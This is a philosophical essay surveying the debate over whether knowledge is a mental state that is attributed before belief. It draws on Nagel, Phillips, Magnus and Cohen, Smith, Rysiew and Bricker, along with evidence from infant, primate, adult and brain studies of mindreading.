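In *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, the philosopher Evan Westra suggests why luck makes a belief harder to track. Williamson's single map of the world is enough to track people who know. But someone who is right by luck may be wrong after the next change, so an observer has to keep a separate record of what that person thinks. Westra predicts that knowledge will no longer be easier to track than belief whenever observers have to watch for differences between someone's view of the world and the world itself. For example, Lois Lane knows that Superman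 can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man, so working out what she knows should be as demanding as working out what she believes.

### Whether a simpler notion would do

Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind would let an infant predict where Sally will search without attributing knowledge or belief to her. As Nagel explains it, the infant keeps track of which objects are within each person's field, given where the person is facing and what is in the way. A person "encounters" an object in her field and "registers" it at the place where she last encountered it. The infant expects her to act accordingly, so if the object moves while she is away, the infant predicts she will look in the wrong place.

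Registration links a person to an object and a place, not to a proposition, which is something true or false that a "that" clause can express. Apperly and Butterfill therefore expect it to have limits. For example, if a robot is red on one side and blue on the other, and someone mistakes it for two robots, an infant who relies on registration should not be able to recognize the mistake.

Nagel replies partly by arguing that the registration account supports her own view. A person can encounter only what is really there, so this account also derives something like a belief from a relation that people can have only to real things. Josef Perner, who has proposed a similarly minimal account, concedes that the facts a person has registered end up working much like the content of a belief.

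She also argues that registration is too simple for some of the tasks. In Krachun's experiment, the chimpanzees did not know where the food was, so they could not represent the human as having registered it in a particular place. With a misleading package, an observer has to combine what the agent sees with what the agent knows about such packages, and this kind of inference is much easier to explain if people attribute propositions. There is some evidence that infants go beyond registration too. In a 2015 study, how 18-month-olds helped an adult seemed to depend on whether the adult knew that an object that looked like a rock was really a sponge.

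Nagel says only that minimal accounts will be in trouble at a given age if mindreaders of that age reliably pass tests like Krachun's. Infants could use registration at first and acquire the concepts of knowledge and belief later, in either order. Her argument makes it plausible that we work out an agent's beliefs from some contact the agent has had with the facts. But Butterfill can accept this and still dispute the claim about dependence.

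### The wider case for knowledge before belief

*Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2021) surveyed evidence from several fields and concluded that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. The paper uses four features to distinguish attributing knowledge from attributing something similar. Knowledge is factive, meaning that only truths can be known; it is more than true belief; other people can have knowledge that the observer lacks; and it is not tied to one of the senses. This last feature separates knowing from seeing. In one study, 15-month-olds treated a person as aware of a ball's new position even though her back was turned, because she had made it roll by tilting a ramp.

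The survey also covers adults. In a 2018 study by Phillips and others, participants read about someone and then said, as quickly as they could, whether that person "knows" or "thinks" something. They were faster to attribute knowledge than belief, and faster to deny it too. French speakers showed the same pattern, although the French verb for thinking is more common than the one for knowing. If people had to attribute a belief before they could attribute knowledge, questions about knowledge should have taken longer to answer. People might be slower to attribute belief because "thinks" is an odd word to use of someone who plainly knows, but this does not so easily explain why they were also slower to deny belief.

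Other findings are harder to interpret. Adults doing a distracting task made errors when predicting the actions of someone with a false belief, but not those of someone with knowledge. Because the belief was false, this result could support either Nagel's division or the division by accuracy. In questionnaires by John Turri and Wesley Buckwalter, people's judgments about whether someone knew something depended mainly on whether it was true and whether the person should act on it. Whether the person believed it made no detectable difference. In another study by Turri, judgments about knowledge were also better than judgments about belief at predicting what people expected someone to do. But participants in these studies gave considered answers to written stories, which may not reflect how people read minds in the moment.

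In one case, a student called Kate has studied hard but is not confident that she remembers when Queen Elizabeth died. She decides to guess and correctly writes 1603. Most participants said Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, but only a small minority said she believed it. Phillips and colleagues take this as evidence that people can attribute knowledge without attributing belief.

Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, agrees with their conclusion but thinks Kate does believe it. On her explanation, knowledge is easy enough to attribute that people can do so in a borderline case where they fail to attribute belief. Her main complaint is about the four features. Belief is not tied to one of the senses either, and other people can have true beliefs that we lack. Saying that knowledge is "not just true belief" does not explain what more there is to it or how an ape could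 recognize it. Someone who knows where an object is will also reach for it in the same place as someone who has only a true belief about where it is, so an observer who predicts the reach may have attributed either knowledge or true belief.

Nagel would replace the list with the single condition that knowledge is a state of mind a person can have only toward truths. Suppose a zebra is hiding in a cage and a visitor sees only a donkey painted to look like one. If he says there is a zebra in the cage, he will be right, but his state of mind is of a kind that could have been false, so it is not a safe guide to what is there. On this proposal, we get belief by relaxing the condition to allow falsehoods as well. To recognize that a belief is true, an observer has to work out what someone believes and then separately check whether it is true.

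In *Actual Knowledge*, Phillips and colleagues object that this asks too much of apes, which are unlikely to understand that anything is *necessarily* true. In their view, observers simply treat another mind as related to the world as the observers understand it. Nagel could answer that the necessity is a feature of the state, and that nobody has to think about it to recognize the state. An ape would only need to treat whatever another animal knows as part of the world, which would make the two accounts very similar.

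They differ more over whether attributing belief depends on attributing knowledge. Phillips and colleagues leave this open. In *Knowing, Believing, and Acting as if You Know*, Dilip Ninan suggests that it does, because to attribute a belief to someone is to take her to act as if she knew. This would explain why researchers have not found a creature that recognizes belief but not knowledge. It also accounts for the case of Kate, who knows the date but does not act as if she does. Phillips and colleagues call the proposal intriguing but are not yet convinced.

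### Conversation

Many theories of conversation require people to attribute beliefs constantly while talking, which is hard to explain if attributing beliefs takes effort. Westra and Nagel answer in *Mindreading in Conversation* that we mostly track what others know. To attribute a belief, we have to keep its content apart from our own picture of the world, which they call decoupling. We don't have to do this to attribute knowledge.

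If I ask you when tomorrow's meeting is, I assume you know something I don't. When you answer, I normally accept the time as fact, without first recording it as your opinion. If you say the meeting is at 5 a.m., I may doubt whether you know and treat your answer as only what you think. Westra and Nagel expect us to track other people's beliefs mainly when we are clearing up a misunderstanding, deceiving someone or arguing.

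Unlike Westra and Nagel, the psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks mature mindreading involves comparing both one's own view and the other person's with how things objectively are. On his view, adults watching Sally would accept that they themselves might be wrong about where the object is. Westra and Nagel agree that adults can do this but think they rarely do. Their account explains why mindreading looks slow in experiments on belief and quick in conversation, but it relies on reinterpreting earlier work, and they call for further research.

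### Whether this is mindreading at all

Dudley and Kovács (2021), in *Do “knowledge attributions” involve metarepresentation just like belief attributions do?*, suspect that what Phillips and colleagues call attributing knowledge may not involve attributing a mental state. It may not require metarepresentation (representing another person's representation of the world). They argue that if it does, the four features are not enough to distinguish it from attributing belief.

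Phillips and colleagues answer that, if we attributed knowledge in the same way as belief, we would need a further explanation of why people only attribute knowledge of what they themselves take to be facts. They also reject the idea that observers merely track what others have seen. An ape that does not know whether a box contains fruit can still treat another ape as knowing, even though it has no particular piece of fruit to link that ape to. This is a good reply to the simplest alternatives, but it relies heavily on the few experiments in which the observer knows less than the agent.

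Pierre Jacob raises a broader doubt in *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* (Cognition and Culture). If Bob tells Jane that Mara knows, rather than believes, that her key is in her purse, Jane has less reason to wonder whether it is there. But Mara could still fail to open her door, so it is unclear what calling her state knowledge rather than true belief adds to a psychological account of her actions.

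Jacob mainly criticizes a 2019 paper in which Phillips and Aaron Norby compare mindreading to drawing maps. In their example, Anne knows that there is a banana in a box and that Sally does not know this, so she draws Sally's map by copying her own without the banana. Jacob objects that a map without the banana only represents a world with one fact fewer, and does not represent Sally's ignorance, which is a fact about Sally. It is also not clear that ignorance is a mental state, since someone can fail to know about the banana by having no thought about it.

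*Actual Knowledge* gives a partial answer, although it responds to other critics. When a chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for two pieces of food, it takes the piece the dominant has not seen and leaves the piece the dominant has seen. It must therefore be treating the dominant as ignorant of one particular thing, and not just as less informed in general. *Actual Knowledge* also agrees that knowledge is often a poor basis for predicting behavior, and suggests that we came to recognize knowledge in others mainly to learn from them. That is awkward for Nagel, because her fourth step needs knowledge to help explain what people do, though Turri's results suggest that it does this as well as helping us learn.

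Nagel does not need ignorance to be a mental state. We can keep track of a child's hunger by noticing when she is not hungry, without supposing that the absence of hunger is a separate state. Jacob's doubt is more serious for the animal evidence. Like a child who says "she doesn't know", an ape may be noticing only that another individual has no idea about the food. Researchers can rule that out only with a test in which the other individual's belief is true by luck, such as one where the fruit is moved and then put back.

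## From how we see knowledge to what knowledge is

Even if people recognize knowledge without first recognizing belief, knowledge might still consist of belief and other things, and the belief alone might cause people's actions. Nagel therefore has to show that knowledge itself explains action, and that our habit of treating it as a state of mind is evidence about what knowledge is.

### Two Janets and a burglar

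Janet reaches into her bag for her phone both when she knows it is there and when a pickpocket has just taken it. In the first case she then makes her call, while in the second she rummages about and realizes that something is wrong. A defender of belief can explain this difference without supposing that her state of mind differed at the start. She began with the same belief in both cases, and what she found in the bag then changed what she thought.

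According to Nagel, the philosopher Bernard Molyneux argues from such pairs that an explanation which fails "across extremely similar scenarios" probably won't hold up well when circumstances vary in other ways.

Nagel replies that the knowledge-first view also predicts the similarity. If believing something is roughly treating it as if one knew it, the two Janets should start out doing the same thing. She also thinks that comparing them distorts our judgment. To describe the second Janet, we have to imagine a theft she has not noticed, and after that we can describe both women in terms of belief with no further effort. Ordinarily, when we see someone put her phone away, we simply think of her as knowing where it is. This may explain why philosophers find belief the natural starting point, but it does not show that knowledge gives the first Janet a reason to reach for her phone that the second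 Janet lacks.

Williamson describes a burglar who searches a house for hours because he knows the gemstone is there. The example is meant to show that knowledge affects what people do. But stubbornness might explain the burglar's persistence even better, because misleading evidence can make someone stop knowing, while a dogmatic believer may ignore it and keep searching. Nagel answers that we sometimes have good reason not to think a persistent person is merely stubborn.

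A referee suggested to Nagel that "know" sometimes just means "be certain", as when a reader says she just *knew* the butler was the murderer until the last chapter proved otherwise. Following Richard Holton, Nagel thinks the reader is speaking from the point of view she had before the last chapter. The reader could also say that the butler was obviously the murderer until the last chapter, and nobody would conclude that "obviously" has a special sense that allows for falsehood.

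Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, examine another of Williamson's examples. A man knocks at your door and you hide, hoping he will go away. Williamson thinks that whether he takes offence depends more on whether he knows you are in than on whether he truly believes it. For this he needs at least the following, where ≫ means "is much greater than":

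Pr(offended | knows) ≫ Pr(offended | believes truly but does not know)

Magnus and Cohen ask where the difference would come from. If the man still thinks you are in after nobody answers, he will be just as cross whether or not he ever knew it. But the silence may make him reconsider why he thought so, and if he did not know, he may notice that he relied on a bad inference. So knowledge does make offence somewhat more likely, but they see no way to tell whether it makes offence *much* more likely without inventing implausibly precise figures. The difference disappears if we compare the knower with a man whose true belief will survive scrutiny.

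Magnus and Cohen treat Williamson's example of a murderous celebrity in the same way. She kills the witnesses who know about her first crime, because those who merely believe it would not stand up to cross-examination. They reply that a witness with a persistent enough belief is just as dangerous to her.

Nagel doubts that we have any intuitive notion of such a belief, and she adds that it explains very little. To say that someone persists because his belief is of a persistent kind is like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Magnus and Cohen had tried to forestall a similar complaint by saying that whatever will make the belief last is already present when the man knocks, and that a theory of how beliefs persist would identify it. They do not provide that theory, so their explanation is incomplete.

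Still, Nagel's point about intuitive notions only concerns how people ordinarily explain one another. The real cause of a burglar's persistence could be something nobody has an everyday word for. She has some evidence about ordinary explanation, though she calls it superficial. In a large collection of American English, "because he knew" and "because she knew" outnumber "because he thought" and "because she thought" by 68 to 32. Counting "believed" along with "thought" narrows this to 58 to 42.

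Nagel also considers the objection that people are seldom right by luck, so a theory based on belief would lose little by handling such cases badly. She responds that if most true beliefs are knowledge, knowledge is the normal case, which makes it more plausible that mindreading starts with knowledge. That is fair, but it also means everyday life provides few chances to see whether knowledge and mere true belief lead people to act differently.

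### States of mind that change from far away

Magnus and Cohen have a more basic reason for preferring belief. They describe a widely held view that the cause of an action must be present where the action begins. On this view, whatever moves Janet's hand must be in Janet, but whether she *knows* where her phone is depends partly on where the phone is. They conclude that if knowledge has any causal power, it works by "piggybacking on the causal efficacy of belief".

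Magnus and Cohen accept, for the sake of argument, Williamson's reply that belief also depends on a person's surroundings, but they point to theories on which belief has an internal part. On these theories, someone believes that tigers growl if she has a representation in her head that functions as a belief and means that tigers growl. Its meaning may depend on the outside world, but the representation itself is inside her and can affect what she does.

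Williamson argues that belief cannot be split into an inner and an outer condition. Suppose tigers live in the mountains and "schmigers", which look just like them, live in the jungle. A traveller has met both but remembers only the mountain animals, and she believes that tigers growl. In a second case, the animals have changed places and she remembers only the jungle ones, so she still believes that tigers growl. A third case combines her inner condition from the first case with the surroundings from the second. She remembers the mountain animals, but these are schmigers, so her belief is about schmigers. If believing that tigers growl consisted of an inner condition and a separate outer one, she would meet both in this third case and so believe that tigers growl, which she does not.

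Magnus and Cohen answer that the two conditions are not separate, because both concern the same representation. The representation she acts on has to come from tigers, but in the mixed case it comes from schmigers. The inner part can therefore cause her action even though we cannot vary the two conditions independently. This is a good reply, and it leaves belief with an advantage over knowledge as a cause of action.

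Nagel questions whether good explanations have to be local, leaving open what beliefs are made of. She draws a comparison with intuitive physics. A moving object seems to be driven by an impetus of its own, even when we know it isn't. Yet we anticipate its path by taking account of outside factors such as gravity and friction. Nagel suggests that we attribute knowledge in a similar way. We work out what someone knows from how she is related to her surroundings, such as what she is facing. Because we are aware only of the result, her knowledge seems to lie entirely within her.

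If so, we should not much trust the feeling that a shot in a Washington theatre could not change a distant citizen's state of mind. But the comparison is weaker as a defence of non-local causes, because gravity affects how a ball moves, while Lincoln's death did not affect what the citizen said or did until she heard about it.

The philosopher Martin Smith, in *The Cost of Treating Knowledge as a Mental State*, asks how often such changes would happen. He calls a change in someone's mental state "switching" if no change inside the person's body brings it about. Many philosophers already accept some switching, because they hold that what people believe or perceive depends partly on their surroundings. Smith compares what different views would allow:

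| What the mental state depends on | Example of a switch | Speed | Range | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural substances | Someone moves unawares to a planet whose "water" is a different chemical, and eventually has beliefs about that instead | Slow | Near | Rare |
| Other people's use of words | An American settles in Britain, where "chicory" means a different plant | Slow | Near | Common |
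| The object one is pointing at | Someone secretly swaps an apple for an identical one | Fast | Near | Rare |
| Whether one really perceives something | A hologram instantly replaces a cube one is looking at | Fast | Near | Rare |
| Whether one knows something | Someone repaints a local shop while one is abroad | Fast | Far | Common |

"Near" means within the part of the world that is affecting the person fairly directly. Only knowledge allows switching that is fast, far away and common, and Smith thinks "common" is an understatement. He stopped knowing that his bin was on the kerb when a neighbor wheeled it in, and he stopped knowing that his daughter had four teeth when a fifth came through. If an astronaut adrift billions of miles away shaves his head, his friends on Earth at once stop knowing that he has a full head of hair, hours before light from the event could reach them.

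Many philosophers, including Williamson, hold that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose Smith shaves his head on a whim at ten o'clock, but could easily have done so at 9:40. His friends could then easily have been wrong at 9:40 to think he had hair, so they had already stopped knowing it. If knowledge is a mental state, this leads to the even stranger result that his act at ten changed their mental states twenty minutes earlier.

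A defender could reject this requirement on knowledge, though Smith needs it to hold only in some cases. It seems better to deny that the later act *causes* the earlier change. A wound can be mortal on Monday because the victim dies on Friday, but the death does not cause anything on Monday. Smith agrees that it is unremarkable for knowledge to depend on later events in this way, but finds it much harder to accept that a state of mind could.

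Smith presents this as a drawback of the view, not a refutation. The drawback is considerable for Nagel because she values mental states for their role in explaining what people do, and many of the switches Smith describes would leave people's behavior unchanged for days.

### Having parts and being mental

In a commentary published with Nagel's paper, Patrick Rysiew argues that whether knowledge is mental and whether it is composite are separate questions. Nagel's homicide comparison makes them easy to confuse. Homicide is not a mental state because one of its parts is a death, not because it has parts. Regret might consist of believing that one did something and wishing that one had not, and it would still be mental. A lack of parts does not make something mental either, since electrons have no known parts.

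If Nagel shows that knowledge is not composed of belief and other conditions, she removes a common reason for denying that it is mental, but she still needs a reason for thinking that it *is* mental. Smith makes the related point that someone can deny that knowledge is a mental state while doubting that anyone could analyze it into parts. They need only hold that two people could share all their mental states and still differ in what they know.

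Rysiew also distinguishes the order in which we learn concepts from the order in which we should analyze them. This distinction bears on the second step of Nagel's argument, that nobody could recognize knowledge before belief if the concept of knowledge contained the concept of belief. A small child may use "uncle" for a friendly man who visits on Sundays long before she understands what a parent's brother is, but the adult concept of an uncle still contains the concept of a brother.

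Nagel could reply that the child is not yet recognizing uncles as such. But Rysiew can ask whether young children recognize knowledge as such. They might rely on the shortcut that seeing is knowing, and so keep track of who knows what without considering anyone's beliefs. Similarly, we can often tell from people's complexion whether they are healthy without thinking about their hearts or lungs, but it does not follow that health has nothing to do with those organs.

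To answer this, Nagel would need evidence that mindreaders respond to more than one familiar sign of knowledge. They should recognize knowledge in someone who has heard or worked out a fact, but not attribute it to someone who is looking straight at a convincing fake. Some of the infant evidence helps her, such as the finding that 15-month-olds treated a person as aware of a ball's position even though that person's back was turned. The mixed results on whether apes track what others hear do not help her.

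Even complete success here would not fully answer Rysiew's objection. A doctor may be able to recognize health by many different signs, but that does not show that health has no parts. Nagel would also need to show that knowledge explains behavior in ways that belief, together with truth and other conditions, does not. The burglar example was meant to show this, but Magnus and Cohen's reply leaves doubt about whether it does.

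### Prediction and truth

Nagel acknowledges that showing how we naturally see knowledge may not show what it is. She imagines someone having second thoughts about whether Janet knows where her phone is, because a thief might have taken it or it might even have dissolved. Perhaps Janet is just lucky that neither happened, and we should credit her only with a true belief.

Nagel denies that this seemingly more careful approach generally makes us better at predicting what Janet will do. We are not good at reasoning about so many possibilities, and if we keep inventing them without any sign that something is wrong, we may end up with no prediction at all. The same doubts would also undermine attributions of belief, because it is hard to say what Janet believes unless we assume that her beliefs reflect what a person in her position would ordinarily know.

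Nagel gives a good answer to a skeptic, but defenders of the composite view don't have to be skeptics. They can agree that Janet knows where her phone is and that we are right to expect her to reach for it. On their view, we predict this correctly because anyone who knows something also believes it. Both sides should expect mindreading to succeed, so its success does not favor either of them.

Adam Bricker, in *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)*, partly supports Nagel's conclusion but rejects this argument for it. He objects that a method can predict an outcome well without correctly identifying what produces it, a problem he says Aidan McGlynn noticed earlier. For example, people can predict the winners of tennis matches surprisingly well by choosing the player whose name they recognize, but being recognized doesn't make someone good at tennis.

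Nagel might reply that people can bet on a familiar name without thinking that familiarity wins matches, but when we expect Janet to reach into her bag because she knows her phone is there, we treat her knowledge as a cause. Nagel's own example from physics is harder to answer. We seem to see an inner impetus driving a ball, and we anticipate the ball's path well enough to catch it, but there is no such impetus. Nagel allows that we should correct some of our impressions of other minds, such as our bias towards our own point of view. She needs a reason to think that our impression of knowledge as a mental state does not need correcting too.

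### Evidence from the brain

Bricker tries to link how we see knowledge to what knowledge is with a principle he calls neurocognitive parity. He argues that if people's judgments about knowledge are evidence of its structure, then so is the way their brains reach those judgments. He supports this with a 2020 study in which he recorded electrical activity in people's brains while they judged cartoons showing characters who knew, believed or were ignorant of something.

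People usually have to suppress their own view of a situation to work out what someone else believes. Bricker found no comparably strong suppression when people attributed knowledge. He also found no significant difference in response times, whereas Phillips and others had found that people attribute knowledge faster than belief. Neither study fits the idea that belief comes first. The suppression finding would be most informative if the comparison were with true beliefs, because attributing a false belief requires people to set their own view aside anyway.

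Bricker then argues that people's judgments about simple cases of perceptual knowledge reflect the structure of knowledge and that, by the parity principle, the processes behind those judgments do too. Since these processes treat knowledge as a mental state, Bricker concludes that knowledge is a mental state in such cases.

He claims only that knowledge is "at least sometimes" a mental state, because the direct evidence covers only simple perceptual knowledge and the brain might treat other knowledge as a composite. If it did, he would be willing to say that some knowledge is mental and some is composite. He concedes that this might make what counts as knowledge depend on how people attribute it, which some philosophers would find unacceptable.

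Rysiew's comparison with complexion is also a problem for this argument. Someone who judges health by complexion may nearly always be right, even though the steps in her thinking do not correspond to what health consists of. Bricker could reply that her judgments detect health without reflecting its structure, but then he has to show that our judgments about knowledge do more than detect it. He points out that his participants made almost no errors and showed brain activity typical of mindreading. This makes it unlikely that they were using a trick unrelated to minds, but "seeing is knowing" could itself be one of the shortcuts people use in mindreading.

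### Knowledge in planning

Butterfill suggests instead basing the claim that knowledge is a mental state on the role it shares with intention in planning, which avoids these problems about attribution. Intentions are hard to reduce to beliefs and desires, but nobody denies on that basis that they are mental, so the difficulty of reducing knowledge to belief is no reason to deny that knowledge is mental.

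A woman who intends to take the last bus home stops weighing up other ways of getting back and plans her evening around the bus. This is sensible if she knows when it leaves, but if she realizes she is only guessing, she has a reason to check the timetable first. The proposal has the advantage of not requiring children to recognize knowledge before belief, or anyone to work out beliefs from knowledge. It still has to deal with the problem of the two Janets, because a woman with an out-of-date timetable who wrongly takes herself to know when the bus leaves will plan her evening in the same way.
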